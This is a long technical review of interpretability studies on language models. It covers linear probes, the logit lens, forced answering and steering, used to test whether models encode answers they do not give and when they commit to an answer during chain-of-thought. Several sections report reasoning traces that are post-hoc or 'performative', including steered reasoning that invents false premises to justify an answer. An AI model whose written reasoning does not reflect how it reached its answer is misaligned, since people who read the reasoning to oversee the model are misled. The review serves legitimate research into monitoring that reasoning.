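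A linear probe at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The probe was trained on 29 kinds of logical argument and tested on a thirtieth, with each kind held out in turn. Its verdicts were correct 89.8% of the time.

The model's own margin reached an AUROC of 0.887 with no training at all. It was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for every conclusion, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, so the model always preferred "yes". Villuri and colleagues then replaced zero with a threshold τ:

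answer "yes" if logit("yes") − logit("no") > τ

As with the probe, they fitted τ on 29 kinds of argument and tested it on the remaining one. The best value, about 2.93, raised accuracy to 81.0%, closing 78% of the 39.8-point gap between the model and the probe. Setting τ to the median margin worked just as well and needed no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

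The remaining 8.8 points are the most that could require access to the hidden states, and some of them may come from the probe's training. The larger models had much less to gain:

| Accuracy | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Higher of the "yes" and "no" logits | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| The same logits with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
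| Probe | 89.8% | 95.0% | Not reported |

The 8B model wrote neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Its improvement comes from comparing the two logits directly, which avoids that problem, and not from the threshold.

Ordinary prompting closed the 0.6B model's gap just as well. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin moved almost exactly to zero. The ranking of the margins changed much less (a rank correlation of 0.79), so the examples seem to have worked mainly by moving the threshold. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's. The extra tokens also give the model more computation, so this doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning uncovers the verdict the probe found.

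Even where the threshold worked, the model may not have checked the logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, evidently because many of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own. When an edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises but only 0.592 without them, which is better evidence that the hidden states reflect the argument.

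A second task removed clues of this kind. The model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judged whether a stated final position was correct. On paths of four to six moves, the margin and the probe were both close to chance (0.538 and 0.581). On shorter paths, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin only 0.587, so the hidden states contained information that no threshold on the margin could recover.

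The correction also depends on the wording of the prompt. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar average margin, but 63% to 75% on those where the average differed by two standard deviations. Estimating the threshold from prompts with neutral filler in place of the content gave only 55.9%. When Villuri and colleagues asked for "A" or "B" instead of "no" or "yes", the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because the margin ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order.

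This experiment provides little evidence about whether the correct answer peaks in earlier layers than the model's output. The probe performed poorly in the first few layers and levelled off by layer 16, but an output probe has nothing to learn from a model that always answers "yes", so it can't provide a comparison.

### Adding a probe to the training

Training can change the hidden states as well as the readout. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right 50% to 70% of the time, while linear probes on their hidden states were right 93.5% to 98.9%.

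The gap is hard to interpret because the models answered each question after a worked example, while the probes used hidden states from prompts without one. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, apparently imitating the example, so the prompt may have caused some of the gap.

Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned each model to give the correct answer, then repeated the training with a probe attached 90% of the way through the layers. The second version minimised

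total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The probe loss is large when the probe picks the wrong number. Training adjusts both the model and the probe, so it pushes the layers up to that point towards states from which a linear probe can read the comparison.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, which removed 80.3% of the errors. With the probe loss, average accuracy reached 94.8%, which removed 38.4% of the remaining errors. The effect of the probe loss varied widely between models. Mistral-7B made 84.0% fewer errors than with ordinary fine-tuning and reached 99.3% accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made 17.7% more errors.

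So most of the improvement came from training on the task, without any probe. The models may have learned to use a comparison they already made, or to compare the numbers in a new way. The added benefit of the probe loss suggests that clearer hidden states help, but the new training produced those states, so the result doesn't show that the original model had an answer that could be recovered. Yuchi and colleagues also say they did not test how the models use the comparison when answering.

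### Copying states from written reasoning

Another way to look for a hidden answer is to copy hidden states from a run in which the model reasons in writing into a run in which it must answer immediately. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with school mathematics problems. In each patch, they replaced the state at the last token of the direct prompt with the state at one token of the reasoning, at the same layer. Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the problems correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 19.8%. At least one patch produced the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen.

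In these figures, a problem counts as a success if any one patch produces the right answer, and a chain of 180 tokens tried at 16 layers gives 2,880 patches. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still produced the right answer.

Many successful patches also seem to have worked by restarting the model's reasoning rather than by supplying the answer. In Llama, the model was right 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out full reasoning, and 10.8% of the time when it produced only a final answer. The direct prompt included an instruction not to show steps, so a patch could help simply by overriding that instruction.

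In the follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks and three late layers. On average, 17% of the copied states produced the correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Without any patch, the direct prompt's accuracy was 46% in Llama and 52% in Qwen, so a randomly chosen patch would lower accuracy on average.

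They then averaged each question's successful states into one vector, *c*⁺, and its unsuccessful states into another, *c*⁻. Before the direct run began its answer, they turned its last hidden state to point along

*d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5*c*⁻

without changing its length.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Turned towards *d* for that question | 85% | 86% |
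| Turned towards *c*⁻ for that question | 9% | 16% |
| Turned towards the average *d* for the task | 46% | 50% |

The 85% and 86% accuracies depend on knowing the correct answer, which is needed to sort the states into successful and unsuccessful ones. Each direction therefore already contains information about the answer it is supposed to recover, so the method isn't usable when the answer is unknown. The average direction for a task did not improve accuracy, even on the questions used to build it. A model trained to predict the direction from the direct prompt did not improve accuracy either.

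A useful control would sort the same states by whether they produce a particular wrong answer. If the resulting directions led to that answer as often as the original directions lead to the correct one, the method would show only that the model is easy to steer. The states also come from late layers of a different run, after the model has written some of its reasoning, so their success in producing the correct answer doesn't show that an earlier layer of the direct run held it.

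### Choosing the layer and the moment

No single layer is best for every model. In Halawi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with false examples diverged from accuracy with correct ones around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. For the mathematics patches, the best layer was 17 of 32 in Llama and the last of 28 in Qwen. Chuang and colleagues found that the best fixed layer for DoLa depended on the data, so they had the program choose a layer for each token. They still used labelled questions to set the range of layers it could choose from.

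With enough labelled questions, researchers can pick a good layer for one task and one model, but choosing the best layer for each question is much harder. Suppose five layers each produce "yes" or "no" at random. At least one of them will be right 97% of the time, but a program without access to the correct answer can't identify which one. The correct answer can therefore appear in at least one layer for nearly every error, and that fact can still be useless for correcting the errors.

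The model's confidence is a poor guide to the right layer. Wynn and colleagues allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32 onward because the models were often confident in wrong answers before that. Huang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that both ended with high confidence, and found that the top token's lead grew the same way in both groups. Some similarity was inevitable because they selected both groups for high final confidence, but a program using only this lead could not have detected the errors.

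A detector that flags correct answers as errors can cancel the benefit of fixing the real errors. For example, a model might answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a detector might flag 80 of the 100 errors along with 90 correct answers. If a reading from an earlier layer fixes half of the flagged errors, 40 more answers are correct. If the same reading spoils a third of the flagged correct answers, the net gain is only 10. If it spoils half, 45 correct answers are lost, and the total is 5 lower than the model's score without the correction.

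Villuri and colleagues' 4B model shows this with real errors. The probe gave the correct verdict on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 conclusions that the model judged wrongly. But using the probe for every conclusion would raise accuracy only from 93.2% to 95.0%, or by about 22 answers, so the probe must also have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly. El-Shangiti and colleagues' correction for image counting has the same problem because it also relies on a detector to decide which answers to revisit.

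## When a model settles on the answer it will give

A model has committed to an answer once its preferred answer stops changing. Like "before", "committed" means one thing for layers and another for tokens.

Commitment by layer concerns a single position in the text. Suppose the logit lens, or another method, gives a leading answer *a*ₗ after each layer *l*. If *L* is the last layer, the commitment layer is

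the smallest *l* for which *a*ₗ = *a*ₗ₊₁ = … = *a*_L

Commitment by token locates the point in the text where a model settles on its answer as it writes. At each token, researchers use some method to estimate which answer the model would favour if it had to reply there. The commitment token is the first one from which that answer stays the same until the model states it.

Even when an answer ranks first only in the late layers, this can happen early in the text. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B had to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands. At the question mark, the logit lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34, before the model had written any reasoning or named Australia.

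Probe accuracy is measured over many questions, while commitment depends on how the candidate answers rank on one question, so an early peak for the correct answer doesn't show that the model has committed to it. A probe may recover the correct answer from a layer where the readout ranks another answer first or ranks the candidates equally, as after layer 1 of the two-number example. On an error trial, the correct answer can lead for some layers, but under these definitions the model can't commit to it, because the wrong answer leads at the end.

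A successful output probe doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer either. As with the lists of apples, the probe may predict the reply from features of the prompt before the model favours that reply.

### Late rises within the layers

In Venkatesh's counting experiments, the wrong answer became fixed 86% to 93% of the way through the layers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similarly late change in models that write out their reasoning. At the end of each reasoning step, they used the logit lens on every second layer to find the probability of the correct answer's token, which usually started close to zero and often rose sharply near the last layers. In 12 of 14 tests on Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise came in the final 13% of the layers.

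The pattern depended on the task. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the probability grew 65,600-fold between the first and last layers on a set of mathematics problems, but did not grow on MMLU-Pro exam questions. The size of such ratios means little, because a tiny starting probability is enough to make them large. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.656, for example, is 65,600-fold.

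These curves track the correct answer rather than the answer the model gives, so they don't directly measure when the model settles on its answer. When the model is wrong, it could settle on its answer at any layer without the curve showing it.

The lens can also miss an answer that the model has already worked out. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the lens gave the answer 16 a probability of 0.00 at the step where the model derived it as the minimum value, and 1.00 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16. A late rise in this probability may therefore show when the answer's token becomes likely rather than when the model has solved the problem.

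### Log-odds, onset and lead

Zhang and colleagues measure commitment by token without using a probe or an intermediate layer. They fix a set of possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", and a set of endings that count as each answer, such as "Verdict: yes". At every token, they calculate how probable the model makes each ending if it comes next. The log-odds between the answers are

δ = log *P*(endings that mean "yes") − log *P*(endings that mean "no")

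"Yes" leads when δ is positive and "no" leads when it is negative. The threshold for commitment is 2. At δ = 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no" and has 88% of the probability that the two answers share. Three more definitions complete the measure:

- The answer onset is the first token at which a program that reads the text can tell what the answer is.
- The commitment time is the first token before the onset at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 and after which it never loses the lead.
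- The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the onset.

For example, suppose a model must say whether 3 + 4 + 6 + 2 is even. The sum is 15, so the correct answer is "no". With invented values, the run might look like this:

| Token | δ | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.6 | yes |
| 2 | +0.7 | yes |
| 3 | −0.9 | no |
| 4 | −2.4 | no |
| 5 | −1.5 | no |
| 6 | −3.8 | no |
| 7 | −6.0 | no |
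| 8 | The model writes "no" | |

"No" moves ahead at token 3, but only by 0.9. Its margin passes the threshold at token 4, which is the commitment time. The smaller margin at token 5 doesn't change this because "no" stays ahead. The onset is token 8, so the lead is 8 − 4 = 4 tokens.

At token 1, "yes" was also past the threshold, and nothing at that point showed that it would not be the final answer. The commitment time is therefore known only once the run has finished. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stops at the first δ beyond the threshold if the last three available leaders are the same. In three of their four task versions, it predicted the final answer only 51% to 52% of the time. It nearly always stopped at the start of the reply, before the model had done any of the sums. Rules that also waited for a set fraction of the reply predicted the final answer 90% to 100% of the time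 on new runs.

### Leads in Qwen3-4B

The mean leads of 17 to 31 tokens come from Qwen3-4B, which had to fill in a fixed template before its verdict. A second experiment with stricter templates gave much shorter leads:

| Task | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead | Mean lead with stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* even? | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, with different wording | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
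| The same, with "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is *a* + *b* greater than *c* + *d*? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

Much of the lead in the even-or-odd tasks may come from text that already reveals the answer. The original template listed two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and then the verdict. The median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the total to the verdict. If the stricter templates kept the same lines, their leads of 3 to 5 tokens would start at about the word "even" or "odd". A human reader would know the answer by then, although the program would not yet count it as stated.

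The comparison of two sums is better evidence of an early preference. When the model answered correctly, the median lead was 36 tokens, nearly the whole reply. Its preference had usually settled before it wrote either sum, perhaps because a rough estimate is often enough to tell which sum is larger.

δ follows the model's eventual answer even when that answer is wrong, as it was in eight runs of this task. In those runs, the preference settled later and was weaker than in the correct runs. Its mean lead was 18.6 tokens, compared with 32.9 for correct answers, and the leading answer had changed 5.5 times on average, compared with 0.7. With only eight wrong runs, the size of these differences is uncertain.

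The result also depends on the choice of endings. In one version of the task, when Zhang and colleagues scored only the answer words instead of whole endings, the leading answer differed at about 11% of the tokens they checked.

They also trained linear probes to predict δ from the hidden state at each layer. The probes did best at layers 20 to 23 of 36, so in this task the model's own preference was easiest to decode well before the last layers. Most of these hidden states come from tokens where the model was about to write part of the template, so the last layers may have been mostly predicting that text. The late output peak in picture counting may therefore occur only at positions where the answer comes next.

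### Probes read before the reasoning begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a probe could predict a model's final answer before the model wrote any reasoning. They asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) questions with two possible answers. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Its direction was the difference between the average state when the model went on to answer "yes" and the average state when it went on to answer "no".

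| Task | AUROC of the probes | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | +1 point |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0 points |
| Is a statement about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | +9 points |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | +10 points |

Prediction was nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and worst on the logic task. This suggests that the models often work out their answers on the logic task while they write.

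The probes seem to detect the model's own answer rather than the correct answer. After reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right about only 67% of the anachronisms, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored far lower, unless many of the errors were replies that the researchers' program couldn't read.

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token the model wrote. This flipped correct answers more often than adding a random perpendicular direction of the same length. The difference was clearest in the two largest models. In the smaller models, the random direction also flipped many answers, at rates that levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

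Some of the steered reasoning contained false premises that supported the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player before accepting an implausible sentence about him. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

The steering doesn't prove that the models had chosen an answer before they wrote. The added vector was also present at the tokens that state the answer, where it may have directly raised the score of "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the final answer to separate this direct effect from any earlier one. They think the probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible", from which the answer follows. In the one reasoning model they tried, probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

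### Forced answers on easy and hard questions

Forced answering measures a model's current preference more directly. Researchers cut the reasoning off partway through, add text that makes the model answer immediately, and record the reply. They repeat this at other points in the reasoning to see when the reply stops changing.

*Reasoning Theater* compares forced answers with two other ways of predicting the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b. One is a probe that combines hidden states from all the tokens so far. The other is a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which receives only the text and outputs either the answer the reasoning seems to favour or a statement that this is unclear.

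On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice early, while the text reader caught up later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. The study measures how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss 120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast between the two benchmarks.

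The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and used them on GPQA without retraining, which could have made answers to the hard questions look less decodable than they were. But forced answers need no training and improved just as gradually, so the probes alone don't explain the contrast.

In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 replies on MMLU-Redux (41%), the probe gave the same answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the reasoning. On a question about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's output hardly changed.

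In other replies, the answer changed partway through. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for option B after the model had gone through the choices. At step 38, the reply mentioned a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to option C. An observer who stopped the model at 90% would have recorded B instead of the model's final answer, C.

The answer also wasn't decodable from every token. A linear probe on one token at a time averaged 32% accuracy, barely above chance, while the probe that combined tokens averaged 88%. Probing a single position can therefore give a misleading impression of what a model encodes during long reasoning.

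### The sentence that raises confidence most

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning in gpt-oss 20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the model's top answer after sentence *i*, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

*i*\* = the *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

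If the probabilities after each of four sentences are 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence. In gpt-oss 20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so confidence tended to jump rather than build up slowly. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss 20b, depending on the test. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its levels with no reasoning and with the full reasoning.

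These percentages apply only to a selected set of runs. Scalena and colleagues left out problems that a model solved without reasoning, and runs in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Every remaining run therefore had to include a large rise in confidence at some point, and the sample excludes many of the questions on which a model has the answer from the start.

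Before the boundary, many runs contained a confident answer that the model later dropped. These answers had an average probability of 0.69. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss 20b's runs with such answers averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for runs that went straight to the final answer.

To test the later text, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss 20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems and forced a new answer. The table gives the share of runs in which the answer stayed the same:

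| Numbers changed | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they also removed all the later text, so the model had no intact sentences to rely on. It could still read the intact earlier reasoning when they changed the later numbers. Changing half the numbers after the boundary still altered 28% of the answers, so the later text could also affect the result.

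### Forecasts that reasoning rarely corrects

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) forced a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model to answer before it had reasoned. Each prompt contained a question about a future event and, usually, related news articles. On 67% of questions in the main test, the forced answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. The figures were 64% and 56% for two sets of less familiar questions. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation of 0.90 in the main test).

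The remaining 33% to 44% only roughly measures how often reasoning changes an answer, because the researchers drew ten answers at random for each condition, and even two sets of answers with reasoning would sometimes disagree. Reasoning raised accuracy in the main test by only 1.9 percentage points.

When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer in 4% of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72%. In the other 24%, the model presumably switched to a different wrong answer or no longer had a clear top answer.

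Reasoning may look less useful in forecasting than it is in other tasks, because it can't supply a missing fact. A smaller model from the same family was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but 26% to 33% when they didn't. Sarfati and colleagues found that when the larger model's forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from its list of likely candidates.

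### Explanation or check

If a model's preference settles early, the model might use the later text only to explain an answer it already favours. Alternatively, it might use the text to check a provisional answer and sometimes change it. An answer that stays the same is consistent with both possibilities, because a check that finds no mistake would leave the answer unchanged.

Suppose a model's first answer is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and checking corrects half of the 100 errors. The answer changes on only 5% of questions, yet the error rate falls by half. So the later text can matter even when the model rarely changes its answer. A more informative measure is how often the model changes a wrong first answer on problems where it has the information to find the mistake.

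The forecasting result favours explanation, at least for that model, because 72% of the wrong first answers did not change. This evidence would be stronger if the prompts had contained the missing facts. Cox and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the reasoning with three dots in runs that had ended correctly. The answer changed in at most 20% of runs for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But with only two possible answers, a model that guessed would still give the same answer half the time, so a 20% rate of change could mean that up to 40% of the answers had become guesses.

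Li and colleagues make a stronger claim for explanation. In 314 replies with steps they call "confabulated", the committed answer never changed during those steps. But they had selected steps in which the probability of the correct answer hardly moved, which would have excluded most steps where checking changed the answer. More useful evidence is that replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing other steps lowered it more.

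The evidence that models check their answers comes mainly from harder problems. In Scalena and colleagues' mathematics runs, models dropped some guesses they had been confident in. In *Reasoning Theater*, phrases that signal a change of course, such as "wait", were less than half as common per step in the DeepSeek-R1 replies where the probe stayed above 90% throughout. These phrases therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty about the question, although they didn't reliably appear near shifts in the probe's reading.

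Stopping early also lowers accuracy on some tests. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they saved about 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond they saved about 33% and lost no accuracy. The loss on MMLU-Redux might come from cutting off useful checking or from the probe's mistakes.

Even when a probe can predict a model's answer almost perfectly before the reasoning starts, different reasoning can still change that answer. Cox and colleagues tested five models on questions about anachronisms, a task for which the models barely needed reasoning. Probes predicted the answers that the models gave after their own reasoning with an AUROC of at least 0.988. But when the researchers replaced that reasoning with a version that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer, more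 than half of each model's correct answers changed.

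## Why the order of layers is not a timeline of reasoning

Suppose a ground-truth probe peaks at layer 15 of a model and an output probe at layer 25. These peaks support the conclusion that the model first computed the correct answer and then selected another only if several other things are true. The model must use the information that the first probe finds, at about the layer where the probe finds it. The probes must detect the truth and a decision, rather than something correlated with them. The later computation must start from the earlier result. The order must also hold within single questions, because an average across questions can show an order that doesn't occur in any of them.

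### Decodable information that the model may not use

Brain researchers have run into the same problem. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes a case in which a hidden cause affects both a feature of brain activity and the person's response, so the feature predicts the response without contributing to it. In a language model, the prompt can be such a common cause, because it determines the state at layer 15 and also determines the answer by other routes.

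*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. In one task, the models judged whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Linear probes decoded the truth of these negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers. Since the truth was about equally decodable whether or not a model used it to answer, probe scores could not show which models used it.

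In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems in writing, trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be wrong, and tried to change a model's answers using the signal the probe had found. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 new problems. It reached 0.787 on 89 cases when given only the first reasoning step, with a wide confidence interval (0.634 to 0.840). A classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.59.

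"First" refers here to token order. Across the layers, the signal was strongest 70% to 85% of the way through the model. The probe also predicts only that an answer will be wrong, and doesn't identify the right one.

Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to improve accuracy. In the first, they changed the hidden state *h* along the probe's direction *w*, scaled to length 1:

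*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *w*)*w*

Setting α = 1 removes the state's component along that direction, and larger values reverse it. Removing it changed accuracy from 53% to 55% in the 3B model and from 60% to 61% in a 7B model. In the second test, the researchers used the probe to pick the best of 12 solutions by the 3B model. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. Asking the model to revise its wrong solutions raised accuracy by one point, even when the researchers told it exactly when to revise. Finally, they mixed hidden states from correct solutions into new attempts at the same problems. In the 3B model, an equal mixture lowered accuracy from 65% to zero.

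The paper's title calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal", but the four experiments don't support this claim equally well. The experiments on picking and revising solutions test whether researchers can exploit the signal, not whether the model uses it. The mixing experiment produced incoherent text, which could happen whenever a state from one solution doesn't fit into another. Removing the direction is the most relevant test, and the result suggests that accuracy hardly depends on that direction.

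Even that result is not conclusive, because later layers can undo a change. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at one layer and shifted the probe readings there, but the shift disappeared within a few layers. When it steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. Other directions related to correctness do seem to affect the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered six models along such a direction on factual questions and reports a specific effect of at least 4 percentage points in each.

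### A signal that is easiest to decode before it has an effect

Information can also have no measurable effect at the layer where it is easiest to decode. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers had four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and never stated their credentials. Just before the model wrote each reply, a probe classified the other speaker's level. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance (25%) by layer 40.

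Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations in which one speaker's expertise differed. At a chosen layer *L*, they added the difference between the two hidden states to the state in the target conversation, and measured the effect with a probe at the last layer:

*E*(*L*) = (*p*_patched − *p*_target) / (*p*_source − *p*_target)

Here *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the level of expertise in the source conversation. If *p* is 0.2 in the target, 0.7 in the source and 0.6 after the patch, the effect is 0.8. The average effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40.

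The high values late in the model are not very informative, because adding the whole difference turns the target's state into the source's. The effect therefore has to approach 1 near the last layer, whatever the state contains. At layer 8 the effect is near zero, probably because later layers can still attend to the original conversation, which the patch left unchanged at all other positions.

The experiment also doesn't show much effect on what the model writes. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, but two measures of the overall change in next-token probabilities were only about 10⁻⁸, so the next token would almost always have been the same. The measured effect was therefore mostly on the last-layer probe, in a part of the model where expertise could hardly be decoded.

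### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

A probe can be most accurate at a later layer than the ones where steering works best, so its peak does not necessarily mark where information takes effect. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, compared probing and steering in a version of Qwen3-4B. Their probes predicted whether the model would prefer a short-term or a long-term option, and were most accurate at layer 26 of 36 (99.2%). Steering the model by adding a vector derived from a probe changed the preference most at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22 it made the long-term option about 3.4 times as likely relative to the short-term one, and the effect weakened from layer 23 onwards.

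Probe accuracy peaked at 99.2%, and the probes at layers 19 to 22 may have been nearly as accurate. If so, the gap between the two best layers would be weak evidence of where the information is. The gap could exist because a vector added later has fewer layers left to act on it.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, made the same comparison for emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images:

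| Model | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers) | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers) | 10 | 19 |

Steering worked best before the reading peak in two of the models and after it in the third, MiniCPM. MiniCPM is the weakest case, because steering it towards joy at four layers at once had no clear effect. Its "best" steering layer may be the highest point of an almost flat curve.

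Wang and colleagues report that steering Qwen towards joy was about 26 times as effective in the middle-to-late layers as at the reading peak. That figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Comparing layer 18 alone with layer 27 alone is fairer and gives a ratio of about 7, though the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Layer 27 is the last layer, since numbering starts at 0, so no attention block follows it and a vector added there can influence the next token only through the readout.

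The layers that are best for probing can also be best for steering. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many passes instead of writing it token by token. In a model called MDLM, probes worked best at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In another, SEDD, the same layers were best for both.

Even within one layer, the best direction for reading is not always the best for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 when its instructions conflicted. Steering along the direction that best separated the two kinds of case raised the main score only from 0.132 to 0.156, while steering along the average of four separate probes raised it to 0.530.

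*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a more extreme case at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B. The direction that most affected the model's behaviour identified which of two tasks the model was doing only 54.0% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

One remedy is to restrict probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), this restriction improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, and the probes detected the concepts nearly as well as before.

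### Steering where decoding fails

In the opposite case, a vector changes the answer even though no decoder recovers the answer from the hidden states. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are the average difference between a model's hidden states with and without worked examples of a task. Adding such a vector when the prompt has no examples can make the model perform the task.

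Across 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf found ten task-model combinations where adding a vector led the model to produce the correct answer, but the logit lens almost never ranked the correct token in its top ten at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital city 88% of the time, while the lens detected it in at most 5.6% of cases. An MLP probe could recover the answer in five of the ten combinations, but every decoder failed in the other five.

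Part of this gap seems to come from the scoring. The lens gives the model's own output at the last layer, so it should show the right capital there after successful steering. Yet it showed the capital in at most 7.8% of steered cases. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, but the lens scoring checked only for the first token of the answer. If the model often wrote something else first, such as "the city of", the lens would miss a correct answer.

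A function vector also doesn't need to contain the answer. Nadaf argues that it works like an instruction, roughly "name the capital", which later layers carry out. A vector can therefore strongly affect the answer without encoding it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) provides clearer evidence from a small image model that counts up to ten squares and rectangles. The model has 12 layers and divides each picture into patches. Its answer comes from one extra position, the CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture.

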